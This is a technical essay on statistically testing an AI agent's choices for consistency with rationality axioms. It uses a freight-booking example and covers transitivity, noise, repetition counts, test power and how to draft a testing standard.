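The standard's writers also have to decide before the test which disagreements count. Disagreements caused by order or wording do, because under the sample outcome list neither changes the lottery. Disagreements between choices and prices should count if the agent will both choose and price options at work, for the same reason that two roles have to agree when they can trade the same bookings. If the company uses the agent only to pick carriers, the writers can leave prices out.

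When the writers decide that a difference does not count, they must say how to combine the conflicting answers. The agent that books whichever offer comes first might score the first offer 3 points higher when it is air and 1 point higher when it is rail. Under Buchanan and Foster's correction, this agent prefers air. Under Mazeika and colleagues' averaging, it is indifferent, because it picks each carrier half the time. Under Tak and colleagues' scoring, it violates completeness. A tester who chose the method after seeing the answers could therefore get any of these three results.

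## Telling random variation from a violation

An agent can also contradict itself when nothing about the question changes, because a language model normally samples its answers. Suppose the freight agent ranks air above rail and rail above sea, but picks the higher-ranked offer in each pair only 80% of the time. A tester who asks about each pair once will see a cycle in 16% of runs, although the agent's ranking contains none. Charging a fee hardly helps, because an agent that sometimes picks the lower-ranked booking will sometimes pay a dollar for it.

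The axioms do not mention choice probabilities, so the standard has to state which ones count as transitive.

### Two versions of transitivity

Write P(p, q) for the choice probability of p over q, meaning how often the agent picks p when a tester repeats the question. The simplest requirement is weak stochastic transitivity:

> If P(p, q) ≥ 1/2 and P(q, r) ≥ 1/2, then P(p, r) ≥ 1/2.

The first requirement treats the majority choice as the agent's preference and any other choice as an error. The second assumes no errors and uses a mixture model, in which the agent has several transitive rankings and draws one at random each time it chooses. The probability that it chooses p over q, P(p, q), is then the total probability of the rankings that put p above q.

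No ranking can put air above rail, rail above sea and sea above air. At most two of the three can hold at once, so in a mixture the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Psychologists usually write this as the triangle inequality:

> P(p, q) + P(q, r) − P(p, r) ≤ 1.

For up to five options, choices that satisfy all the triangle inequalities always fit some mixture. Larger sets need further conditions.

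The two requirements can disagree in both directions:

| Air over rail | Rail over sea | Sea over air | Do majorities cycle? | Does a mixture fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes (sum 1.8) |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes | No (sum 2.1) |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | No | No (sum 2.1) |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | No | Yes (sum 1.9) |

An agent could produce the first row by using the rankings air–rail–sea, rail–sea–air and sea–air–rail on 80% of occasions, each equally often, and their reverses on the other 20%.

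*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a university adviser who lets a student propose two meeting places and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, even though each choice follows that day's ranking of the places by distance.

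However, a mixture can also fit an agent that has cyclic preferences. If the agent follows a strict cycle on a third of occasions and picks at random otherwise, each choice around the cycle has a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The three probabilities add up to exactly 2, the maximum allowed, so the agent passes. Passing therefore shows only that transitive rankings could have produced the choices.

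For a company that wants one booking policy, weak stochastic transitivity seems the better choice. A mixture allows the agent to hold contrary rankings on different days, which is the sort of inconsistency the company is trying to avoid. It would suit an agent that serves many users with different values. R1 then becomes:

> R1 applies to repeated questions. If the agent usually picks p over q and usually picks q over r, it does not usually pay a fee to get r instead of p.

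*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also defines a strong version, under which P(p, r) must be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. This is too strict to use as a standard. Suppose the agent nearly always picks a rail offer with a 52% chance of being on time over one with a 50% chance, because the two are easy to compare, but picks the 50% offer over air half the time. The strong version would require it to pick the 52% offer over air nearly every time, even though that offer is only two percentage points better than the 50% one.

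In practice the strong version fails much more often than the weak one. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of statements from a political science study. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 98.4% of 11,841 ordered triples and the strong version in 80.2%. Swapping the two statements reversed the result in 11% of pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability between 50% and 70%, but in none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 95%.

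### What happened to the evidence about people

In 1969 Amos Tversky had people choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles from a set of five, in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. He screened 18 volunteers for signs of intransitivity and kept eight. Each saw every pair 20 times, with other questions in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Tversky treated the gamble a person chose more often in each pair as the preferred one. For some people these preferences formed cycles, and he concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences.

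Tversky's conclusion spread widely, but his analysis used the wrong probability distribution. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis with the correct distribution and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 citations of the correction.

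Regenwetter and colleagues then tested Tversky's data against a mixture of rankings. Six of the eight people had choice frequencies outside what a mixture allows, but only one person's deviated by more than chance would explain. In the researchers' own experiment, 18 unscreened students chose among three sets of five gambles, again with 20 repetitions per pair. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the mixture model significantly, both from the same student. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences in people.

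Their analysis also shows why counting cycles can mislead. One of Tversky's participants broke six triangle inequalities, but so slightly that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.34). Another broke only one, but the evidence against the mixture was a little stronger (p = 0.20). Many evaluations of language models report only the percentage of triples that are cyclic, which can mislead in the same way.

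I think the evidence from Regenwetter and colleagues supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. It rules out strong cycles in most people, but not mild ones. To estimate the power of their test, they simulated 1,000 random patterns of choice that no mixture of transitive preferences fits, and the test detected 76.6% of them. But many random patterns are far from transitive, and milder violations are harder to detect. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. With 20 repetitions per pair, a similar test would detect the violation in only about 10% of attempts.

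### Transitivity in language models

Song and colleagues applied these methods to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used three sets of five gambles, Tversky's and two newer ones. They gave each model every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. The formats differed in whether they gave chances as fractions or percentages and in how they wrote the prizes. The models had to answer with a single token and had no memory of earlier questions.

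For each combination of language model, format and gamble set, Song and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two statistical models explain the data. They compared each transitivity requirement with a model that allows any choice probabilities, and counted a ratio below 0.316 as a violation. Only 11 of the 600 ratios were that low, ten for the mixture model and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight occurred in formats with percentages.

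The design could produce this apparently good result even if the models ignored the gambles. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders of each pair, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble exactly half the time. That would satisfy both requirements. It would also look like evidence for the mixture model, because choice probabilities of 50% lie in the middle of the small region that mixtures allow. The untuned models' choices consistently favoured the mixture model, possibly for this reason alone. One of the ten published seeds also appears twice, and rerunning a question with the same seed adds no information.

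*Do large language models rank moral values?* analyzes the two presentation orders separately. The team, which includes all three researchers behind the Llama study, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, which made 21 pairs. The team took the situations from an existing collection that people had rated for severity and sorted them into six levels. They asked about every pair at each level in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

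The team read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, rather than repeating questions. The team then tested these probabilities against weak stochastic transitivity, against a single ranking that the model follows at least 90% of the time in every pair, and against a mixture of rankings.

| Model | Sets tested | Majorities do not cycle | One ranking followed at least 90% of the time | A mixture fits |
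|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast | 36 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| All five | 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

A model that answered at random would almost never produce a set without a majority cycle, as the model did in 36 sets, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majorities among seven options are transitive. But the rankings were unstable, since reversing the order of the two situations changed the model's ranking or its violations in 26 of 30 comparisons.

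The low score for mixtures is easy to misread. GPT-5.2 followed one ranking at least 90% of the time in six sets, but a mixture fitted only five, so at least one set passed the stricter single-ranking test and failed the mixture test. This can happen when a model is more certain about some pairs than others. If it picks air over rail and rail over sea 99% of the time, a mixture requires it to pick air over sea at least 98% of the time. A rate of 92% would fail, though few companies would call it irrational.

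When the team averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Yet no mixture had fitted any of Gemini's individual sets. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so a model that passes the mixture test on every set will also pass on the average, but a model can pass on the average after failing on individual sets. A tester should therefore check each wording and order separately before combining them.

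*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about mixtures. The researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in a traffic dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, using 50 items of each kind. They first tested whether one ranking plus independent noise could explain the choices, by checking for strong stochastic transitivity, which any such model must satisfy. This explanation failed in nearly every case, even within a single wording and order. A mixture of noisy rankings often predicted new choices better.

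The results are compatible, because a mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still not fit exactly. But the extra rankings may not be preferences. For city populations, where only one ranking is correct, the fitted mixture for OLMo 3 7B had the equivalent of almost five rankings. That looks more like confusion about the facts than a set of preferences. The method also became less reliable at five components in the researchers' simulations.

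### How noise imitates the Allais pattern

Noise can be a bigger problem in tests of independence, because mixing two options with a third makes them harder to tell apart. In the first question behind R2, for example, the agent chooses between "late" for certain and an 80% chance of "on time" with a 20% chance of "lost". In the second, it chooses between a 25% chance of "late" and a 20% chance of "on time", with "lost" otherwise in both cases.

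Take an agent with utilities of 1 for on time, 0.85 for late and 0 for lost, whose choices follow a logistic curve:

> P(p, q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−40 · (EU(p) − EU(q)))).

EU is expected utility, and the precision, 40, determines how sharply the agent responds to a difference in EU. In the first question the expected utilities are 0.85 and 0.80, so the agent picks the "late" option with probability 0.88. In the second they are 0.2125 and 0.20, a difference a quarter as large, so the probability falls to 0.62.

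If the agent answers each question once, the results are:

| First question | Second question | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Late for certain | 25% late | 55% |
| Late for certain | 20% on time | 33% |
| Gamble | 25% late | 7% |
| Gamble | 20% on time | 5% |

The agent ranks the "late" option higher both times and has no preference that violates independence. Even so, its choices can look like a systematic violation, because the second row is the common ratio effect, the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found in people, and it is more than four times as frequent as its opposite.

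McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) make this argument about experiments on people in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, and they propose asking for valuations instead of choices. In a freight version, the tester would ask the agent which certain rebate is as good as an 80% chance of $100, and then which rebate, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $100. Apart from noise, an agent that maximizes expected utility should name the same amount both times. If the noise is symmetric, neither answer should be systematically higher. The researchers found no systematic violation in the valuations of 900 participants, while the same people's paired choices showed how noise can produce the effect.

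In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) object that valuations have their own bias. Suppose the utility of money is its square root and the correct valuation is $100, which has a utility of 10. Noise that moves the utility up or down by 2 gives answers of $144 and $64, which average $104. In the mixed question, the agent has only a 25% chance of receiving the rebate, so the same noise moves the utility four times as far, by 8. The answers become $324 and $4, which average $164. The average valuations differ by $60 even though the agent satisfies independence.

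They also point out that the bias in paired choices depends on where the noise enters. If the agent's utility for "late" varies between occasions and is above 0.8 on 88% of them, the agent will pick the "late" option 88% of the time in both questions. Its answers would still sometimes contradict each other if the questions were asked in separate sessions, but equally often in each direction. A tester who sees more contradictions in one direction therefore can't tell a violation of independence from logistic noise without further evidence.

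Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose comparing majorities. If the agent picks the first option more than half the time in one question, it should also do so in the other. The logistic agent passes, since 88% and 62% are both majorities. They prove that this test is unbiased under several models of noise, some of which require extra assumptions. When they applied it to 143 earlier experiments, 41% still showed the common ratio effect and 7% showed the reverse. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) used a different method to separate noise from preferences, and also found an effect in people that noise could not explain.

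The majority test seems the best basis for a standard, partly because it needs no prices and works for outcomes such as lateness:

> For repeated questions, R2 requires that if the agent picks p over q most of the time, it does not pay a fee most of the time to get a mixture with q instead of the same mixture with p.

The test needs enough repetitions. If a tester asked the logistic agent each question only five times and compared the majorities, without a fee, the common ratio effect would still appear in more than a quarter of tests.

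### Setting the temperature to zero

To avoid this random variation, a tester might set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If the answer is a single token, this removes the sampling and shows the majority choice in one run. The logistic agent would pick the "late" option in both questions and pass R2. An agent that picks air over rail, rail over sea, and sea over air, each 60% of the time, would produce that cycle on every run.

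At temperature zero, the tester can't see how close each choice was. An agent that prefers air with a probability of 51% gives the same answer as one that prefers it with a probability of 99%, although a slight change in wording could easily reverse the first. The mixture requirement also no longer serves a purpose, because the agent can show only one ranking. Repeating the question doesn't help, since 200 identical answers contain no more information than one.

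Lowering the temperature partway can make an independence test more misleading. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* notes that lower temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring options. If the logistic agent's scores are proportional to expected utility, halving its temperature doubles its precision to 80. The common ratio effect then appears in 26% of runs and its opposite in 1.3%. Contradictions are rarer than before, but the common ratio effect is now 20 times as frequent as its opposite, so the noise looks even more like a preference.

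If a model reasons before it answers, its choice at temperature zero may differ from the one it makes most often when sampling. Suppose 40% of the freight agent's sampled answers begin with the risk of loss and end with rail, while 30% begin with speed, 30% begin with customer complaints, and all of these end with air. The agent then picks air 60% of the time. At temperature zero, it always begins with the risk of loss, because that opening is the most common, and so it picks rail every time.

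A run at temperature zero takes little compute and can help locate the source of a contradiction, but it cannot replace a test at the temperature the company uses.

### How many repetitions

Suppose the agent picks air over rail 60% of the time, and the tester wants to rule out a coin toss. The usual method is to set a threshold that an agent with a true rate of 50% would reach less than 5% of the time. These figures come from the binomial distribution:

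| Repetitions | Picks of air needed | Chance of success if the true rate is 60% | If the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% |
| 50 | 32 | 34% | 86% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 99% |
| 200 | 113 | 86% | Over 99% |

An 80% chance of telling 60% from 50% takes about 160 repetitions. Tversky's 20 were enough only for strong preferences.

The threshold matters however many times the tester repeats each choice. If an agent is indifferent among air, rail and sea and picks at random, chance decides the majority in each pair. Those majorities will form a cycle a quarter of the time, whether the tester presents each pair 21 times or 2,001, so a tester who only compared majorities would fail the agent that often.

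A tester needs a significant result in all three pairs to fail an agent for a cycle. Suppose the agent chooses each option over the next 60% of the time. With 200 repetitions, each pair has an 86% chance of giving a significant result, so the chance of detecting the cycle is 0.86³, or about 64%. The risk of a false alarm stays below 5% for one cycle that the tester named in advance, but it grows if the tester searches through many. Five options allow 20 three-way cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend testing all the inequalities together.

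Mixtures of transitive rankings are harder to rule out. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 70% of the time each, 100 repetitions per pair will almost always be enough to show that its majority choices form a cycle. But the three probabilities add up to 2.1, only slightly above the limit of 2 for a mixture, so it takes about 400 repetitions per pair to have an 80% chance of showing that no mixture fits.

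All these figures assume that the answers are independent, so the tester should run each repetition in a fresh session, or put other shipments between repetitions if a log is part of the configuration. The tester can read the model's output probabilities instead of repeating the question, but only if the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the probability of the final token depends on that reasoning, so the tester still needs to sample.

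Noise also makes R4 unworkable as written. If an agent has no settled choice between two offers, R4 requires it to always pick one of them once that one is made slightly better. Suppose an agent with u(late) = 0.8 and a precision of 40 is indifferent between air and rail. When the tester raises rail's chance of being on time from 50% to 52%, the agent picks rail only 54% of the time. The tester would need about 960 repetitions to have an 80% chance of telling that from a coin toss.

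A larger improvement is more practical. If rail's chance of being on time rises to 60%, the same agent picks it 69% of the time, and about 40 repetitions are enough. An agent whose utility for "late" ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 would still have a gap between the two offers, so its choices might not change at all. However, a test with this larger improvement would not detect a narrower gap.

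## Choosing enough questions, and the right ones

If the freight agent passes a test without contradicting itself, how much that tells us depends on which bad agents would also have passed, and very simple ones sometimes do.

An agent that reports indifference between all options satisfies all four vNM axioms, but it would be useless for booking freight. To expose it, the tester needs to offer it the same option with and without a fee, because a useful agent would prefer to avoid the fee.

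Another agent always picks the option listed first in the message. Its choices look consistent if the tester lists carriers alphabetically, but they form a cycle if the questions are "air or rail", "rail or sea" and "sea or air".

A third agent tosses a coin for each pair of offers and sticks to the result, so repeating a question does not expose it. Like any random chooser, it produces a cycle in a quarter of triples, so it passes a single triple 75% of the time. If ten triples have no question in common, it passes all ten 5.6% of the time (0.75^10).

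### Power against random choice

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an agent that violates the requirement. Ten separate triples have a power of 94.4% against the coin-tossing agent. The same number of questions can do much better or much worse, depending on how the tester arranges them:

| Questions | Chance that the coin-tossing agent shows no cycle |
|---|---|
| 30 pairs, with no offer in more than one pair | 100% |
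| 10 separate triples (30 questions) | 5.6% |
| Every pair from 8 offers (28 questions) | 0.015% |

Pairs that share no offers cannot form a chain, so even thirty thousand of them cannot test transitivity. Asking about every pair from a few offers is a much stricter test, since eight offers contain 56 triples, each of which could violate transitivity.

Economists measure the power of budget tests in a similar way, usually with the method from *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987). The tester simulates consumers who pick a random point on each budget line, and counts how many violate GARP, the condition that the purchases reveal no contradictory preferences.

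The freight agent spent $10 on cargo space in each of the two weeks, with air at $2 and rail at $1 in the first week and the prices swapped in the second. A contradiction requires at least 3⅓ units of air in the first week and at least 3⅓ units of rail in the second. A random buyer meets each condition a third of the time, so the power is 1/9, or 11%. If the prices had stayed the same and the budget had doubled in the second week, the budget lines would not cross. An agent that spent its whole budget could not then violate GARP, so the power would be zero.

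Longer tests are better at detecting random choice. In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) calculated that 75% of random choosers would violate GARP in an experiment on generosity, compared with 9% of the real subjects. In an experiment on gambles, the figures were 91% and 44%. Chen and colleagues estimated that 99.9% of random choosers would violate GARP in the 25-task test of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

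Even that test could not detect every kind of contradiction, because each task involved only two goods. *Ever since Ellsberg* explains that with two goods, a record that violates GARP always contains two purchases that contradict each other directly. A contradiction that appears only in a chain of three or more purchases needs at least three goods, so GPT's high scores don't show whether it would have avoided such chains. Andrews also mentions the two goods and the limited number of budgets, and suggests that richer settings may be more demanding.

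Random choice is also too easy a benchmark. Andreoni and colleagues object that a test can detect random choosers and still miss real violators if the budget lines cross where nobody chooses. In the cargo example, an agent that never buys more than 3 units of air when air costs $2 cannot fail the test, whatever it does the following week.

They suggest building synthetic subjects by drawing each choice from those that real subjects made on the same budget. In one of their examples, 25% of synthetic subjects violate GARP, compared with about 12% of random choosers. When the real choices are different but the budgets are the same, no synthetic subjects violate it. This method can exaggerate the test's power when people have different but stable tastes, because it combines choices that no single person would make together.

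The same problem affects the freight test. The 66 lotteries over on time, late and lost whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1 form 2,145 pairs. In 1,650 of these pairs, one offer is at least as likely to arrive on time as the other and no more likely to be lost. Only the other 495 pairs involve a trade-off between speed and safety.

An agent could always take the clearly better offer when there is one and toss a coin over the trade-offs. Its choices could form a cycle only on triples where at least two of the three pairs are trade-offs, which make up 7,656 of the 45,760 triples, or 17%. The agent would pass all ten of ten randomly chosen triples about 65% of the time, although it has no consistent view of how bad a delay is.

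An agent may also choose arbitrarily only some of the time. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, calculates power against consumers who allocate only a fraction of their spending at random, so power becomes a curve over that fraction instead of a single number. A tester can do the same for pairwise questions. If the agent follows a fixed ranking but settles 20% of pairs by a coin toss, a test of ten separate triples detects the arbitrariness 61% of the time. At 10% of pairs, this falls to 39%.

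### Predictive success

A high pass rate may mean that a theory describes behaviour well, or that almost any behaviour would pass. To separate these explanations, Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, use a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991:

> predictive success = share of records that pass − share of possible behaviour that would pass.

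In budget tests, economists usually estimate the second share as the proportion of random choosers who pass. Only 0.1% of random choosers passed the test given to GPT-3.5-Turbo, so with the usual price format GARP's predictive success nearly equaled the pass rate, at about 0.81 to 0.95 depending on the domain.

Results for shoppers are much weaker. In *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, Demuynck (2015) analysed eight quarters of purchases by 671 Spanish households. GARP scored only 0.0123, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. Demuynck's figures imply that about 92% of the households passed, but about 91% of random spending patterns would have passed too. Andreoni and colleagues note that household incomes tend to grow while relative prices stay fairly stable, so budget lines rarely cross, which is one possible reason for the low score.

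A low score can also come from a test that is too strict. Demuynck tested a theory in which households plan their spending over time and discount the future at a constant rate. The theory scored 0.0013, and the figures imply that only one of the 671 households passed. Testers should therefore report the pass rate and the share of possible behaviour that would pass, not just the difference between them.

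For a single agent with a single record, the pass rate is either 1 or 0. If the agent passes, predictive success equals the power of the test against random choice, so a test report can state that power beside the result. Predictive success is more useful for comparing many agents, but comparisons with few records need care. In Demuynck's simulations with only ten records, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejected a true hypothesis 18% of the time.

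### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester draws 300 triples at random and finds no cycles. If 1% or more of the triples on the list were cyclic, the probability of finding none would be at most 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. The upper limit after n draws with no cycles is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 triples. One cycle among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

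The 300 triples contain 900 questions, and 200 repetitions of each would take 180,000 answers.

A limit of 1% still allows more than 450 cycles among the 45,760 triples. It also applies only to questions drawn in the same way. Real shipments are not random triples, and if most of them involve close trade-offs, the agent may contradict itself far more often at work than in the test.

An agent that always takes the clearly better offer could not have failed on about 250 of the 300 triples. The other 50 show only that the violation rate among triples with at least two trade-offs is below about 6%. Drawing all 300 from those 7,656 triples would be better, because the 1% limit would then apply to the questions on which an otherwise sensible agent might fail.

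Discarding questions can also make a result look better than it is. When Chen and colleagues raised GPT's temperature to 1, 9.8% of its responses were invalid, and they analysed only the valid ones. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a freight agent that refused to answer hard questions could pass on the easy ones alone. The tester should report how many questions the agent did not answer and not replace them with new ones.

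### Searching for violations

Random samples often miss rare violations. If an agent has 20 cycles among the 45,760 triples, a random sample of 300 triples has only a 12% chance of including at least one.

An adversarial search uses the agent's earlier answers to choose questions that it is likely to get wrong. Andrews suggests that a second model could propose the new problems. A simpler search for the freight agent might go as follows:

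1. Estimate u(late) from the first answers, say at 0.7.
2. Find untested pairs of offers with nearly equal expected utility under that estimate, and ask about those.
3. When the agent picks the offer with the lower estimate, look for a third offer that would complete a cycle.

If a tester picks 2,000 triples because they look suspicious and finds 12 cycles, the agent has at least 12 cycles. But 0.6% is not an estimate of how often the agent would produce a cycle on other questions, because the triples were chosen for being likely to reveal one.

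If an agent's answers vary, a search through a long record will also turn up many apparent violations that are only random slips. The tester should therefore repeat the questions behind each violation in fresh sessions and judge it only by the new answers. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the tester has shown that the same search can find cycles planted in a simulated agent.

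A standard can require both a random sample, to estimate an upper limit on the violation rate, and a search for serious exceptions. The tester should keep the two sets of results separate, because adding questions from the search to the random sample would invalidate the limit.

### Accepting agents that are almost consistent

In property testing, a related problem in computer science, a tester tries to determine whether a large object has some property by examining only a small part of it. The tester must accept every object that has the property and, with high probability, reject every object that is far from having it. It may give either answer for objects in between. This makes finite testing possible, because the tester does not have to find a lone flaw that could be anywhere in the object.

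In 2002, Michael Bender and Dana Ron published a property test for cycles. The freight agent's choices can be drawn as a diagram with a point for every offer and an arrow from each chosen offer to the one the agent turned down. The diagram is ε-far from acyclic if removing all the cycles would require changing at least a share ε of the possible arrows. The test picks a random set of offers, has the agent choose between every pair in the set, and rejects the agent if its choices contain a cycle.

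The number of questions grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the margin ε takes about four times as many questions. The number does not depend on the length of the list, so testing 5,151 lotteries takes no more questions than testing 66 at the same margin. The test never rejects an agent without cycles, and it rejects an agent beyond the margin with a probability of at least 2/3. Running it three times with new offers reduces the chance of missing such an agent to at most 1/27, or about 4%.

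The margin counts every answer equally, which can be a serious weakness. The agent described earlier ranks 500 outcomes consistently, except that it pays a fee to get the worst outcome instead of the best. Changing one answer out of 124,750 would make it consistent, so a property tester would almost certainly accept it. No freight company would want that agent, so such an error needs a separate check.

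### Questionnaires that no answers can fail

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, consider what can happen when someone who wants a pass chooses the questions. They imagine Alice, a theorist who designs an experiment to support her theory, and Bob, a sceptical journal editor. A company that tests its own agent is in Alice's position, and a prospective buyer is in Bob's. Alice can't tamper with the answers, but she can choose questions for which any answers would fit her theory. For example, if she asks about thirty pairs of offers and no offer appears in more than one pair, the answers can't violate transitivity.

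The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of a theory is the number of questions in the largest such questionnaire. With any longer questionnaire, at least one set of answers would refute the theory. Basu and Echenique calculate it for choices between pairs of bets whose payoffs depend on which of n possible states occurs:

| Theory | VC dimension | With 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive preferences | Infinite | Infinite |
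| The same, plus independence | At most n + 1 | At most 11 |
| Expected utility | n | 10 |
| Choquet expected utility | Grows exponentially with n | At least 252 |
| Maxmin expected utility | Infinite for 3 or more states | Infinite |

In Choquet expected utility, an agent's probability for "strike or storm" need not equal its probability for a strike plus its probability for a storm, even if the two cannot both occur. Maxmin expected utility uses a set of probability distributions. Both theories allow ambiguity aversion, and Basu and Echenique show that this flexibility makes them much harder to refute.

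Completeness and transitivity alone allow unfailing questionnaires of any length. Adding independence limits them to n + 1 questions, even without continuity, so a standard that omits continuity loses little by this measure.

A theory with infinite VC dimension can still be refuted. For example, a maxmin agent must have transitive preferences, and three well-chosen questions can reveal a cycle. But a buyer cannot rely on the questionnaire's length alone. Basu and Echenique point out that the dimension becomes finite if the theory limits how many extreme distributions the agent's set may have. A standard that permits maxmin preferences could set such a limit or let an independent tester choose the questions.

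These results assume that the agent's utility is proportional to money, and allowing other utility functions would raise all the dimensions. In the freight case, if the probabilities are given and the agent ranks on time above late and late above lost, the only unknown is u(late). Each trade-off has a value of u(late) at which the agent should switch, such as 0.8 for air and rail. One trade-off question can never refute expected utility, because each answer fits some value of u(late). Any two questions can refute it, because at least one of the four possible pairs of answers fits no value, apart from exact ties.

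A test that an agent can fail may still detect only large inconsistencies. If the switching values are 0.1 and 0.9, the two questions catch only an agent that acts as if u(late) were both below 0.1 and above 0.9. Switching values of 0.70 and 0.72 would expose much smaller inconsistencies. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) notes that the VC dimension is known for very few economic models, so most testers will have to simulate agents to find out how demanding their questions are.

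Basu and Echenique show that a tester can learn an agent's preferences well enough to predict its choices, in a standard sense from machine learning, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The number of choices needed grows in proportion to the dimension. A tester who assumes maxmin preferences over three or more states may therefore fit a very long record perfectly and still predict new choices badly. Even for expected utility, the guarantee covers only new questions drawn from the same distribution as the old ones.

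### A checklist for the questions

Before testing the freight agent, the tester can check the questionnaire against this list:

1. **Coverage of the outcome list.** Every difference that counts should vary, including the fee and the chances of late and lost. So should the differences that do not count, such as wording and the order of offers. Offers should appear in several questions so that the answers can conflict.
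2. **Close trade-offs.** Most of the questions should be ones that sensible agents could answer either way. A few with a clearly better offer are enough to show that the agent reads the offers correctly.
3. **High stakes.** The tester should ask directly about the mistakes that would cost the company most, such as paying extra for a certain loss, even if they make up a tiny share of the list.
4. **Unfamiliar domains.** The agent learned from past bookings, so the tester should include routes, cargoes and loss rates that were rare or absent in them. Results for these should appear separately, because a large number of familiar questions could hide a problem.
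5. **Known bad agents as controls.** The indifferent agent, the one that picks the first option and both coin-tossing agents take only a few lines of code each. The tester should put them through the same questions and the same analysis as the freight agent, and revise the test if any of them passes too often. A simulated expected-utility maximizer with realistic noise should go through as well, to check that the test does not fail an agent that conforms.

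## Writing the standard and giving a verdict

Once the tester has chosen the axioms, outcome list, configuration and questions, someone has to write them into a standard that a company can claim to meet and a laboratory can test against. The writers can base its format on existing standards, but they will have to supply the content themselves.

### What existing AI standards cover

The nearest existing standards are the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) adapts older software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose their methods according to each system's risks. The headings in its final draft include data quality, AI models and test coverage, but none concerns preferences. ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (draft, 2026) covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and ISO/IEC's *Red teaming* covers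 attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Another part covers text-to-text generative systems, which would include many freight agents, but its published description does not mention consistent choice.

The European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which lists qualities such as safety, reliability and fairness. Neither body appears to have a standard for consistent preferences. A company could name paid cycles as a risk under the ISO/IEC approach, but it would have to write the requirement and the test itself.

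### The parts of the document

| Part | Example for the freight agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | Agents that choose between two carriers' offers with stated probabilities |
| Outcome list | On time, late or lost, together with the fee |
| Requirements | R1 to R6, each with "shall" or "should" |
| Levels | Three, from a consistent ordering to expected utility |
| Permitted formats | Direct choices, in two orders and three wordings |
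| Sampling plan | 300 triples with close trade-offs, 200 repetitions of each pair, every repetition in a fresh session |
| Threshold | Violations in at most 5% of cases |
| Invalid runs | Rules for refusals, faulty questions and cheating |
| Developer's statement | The level claimed and the exact configuration |

The words "shall" and "should" have fixed meanings in technical standards. Scott Bradner set them out for internet standards in 1997, in a short document known as RFC 2119. "Shall" marks an absolute requirement. "Should" marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. Only a "shall" can lead to a fail. For example:

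> R1. If the agent usually picks p over q and usually picks q over r, it shall not usually pay a fee to get r instead of p.  
> R3. As the chance of the better outcome rises, the agent should switch from the certain option to the gamble at most once.  
> R6. The agent shall usually pick an option over the same option with a fee.

R3 needs only a "should" because an agent that breaks it also violates transitivity or independence, which have their own requirements. R6 is new and is meant to exclude an agent that is indifferent to everything. "Usually" means more than half the time, by a large enough margin for the sampling plan to distinguish the rate from one half.

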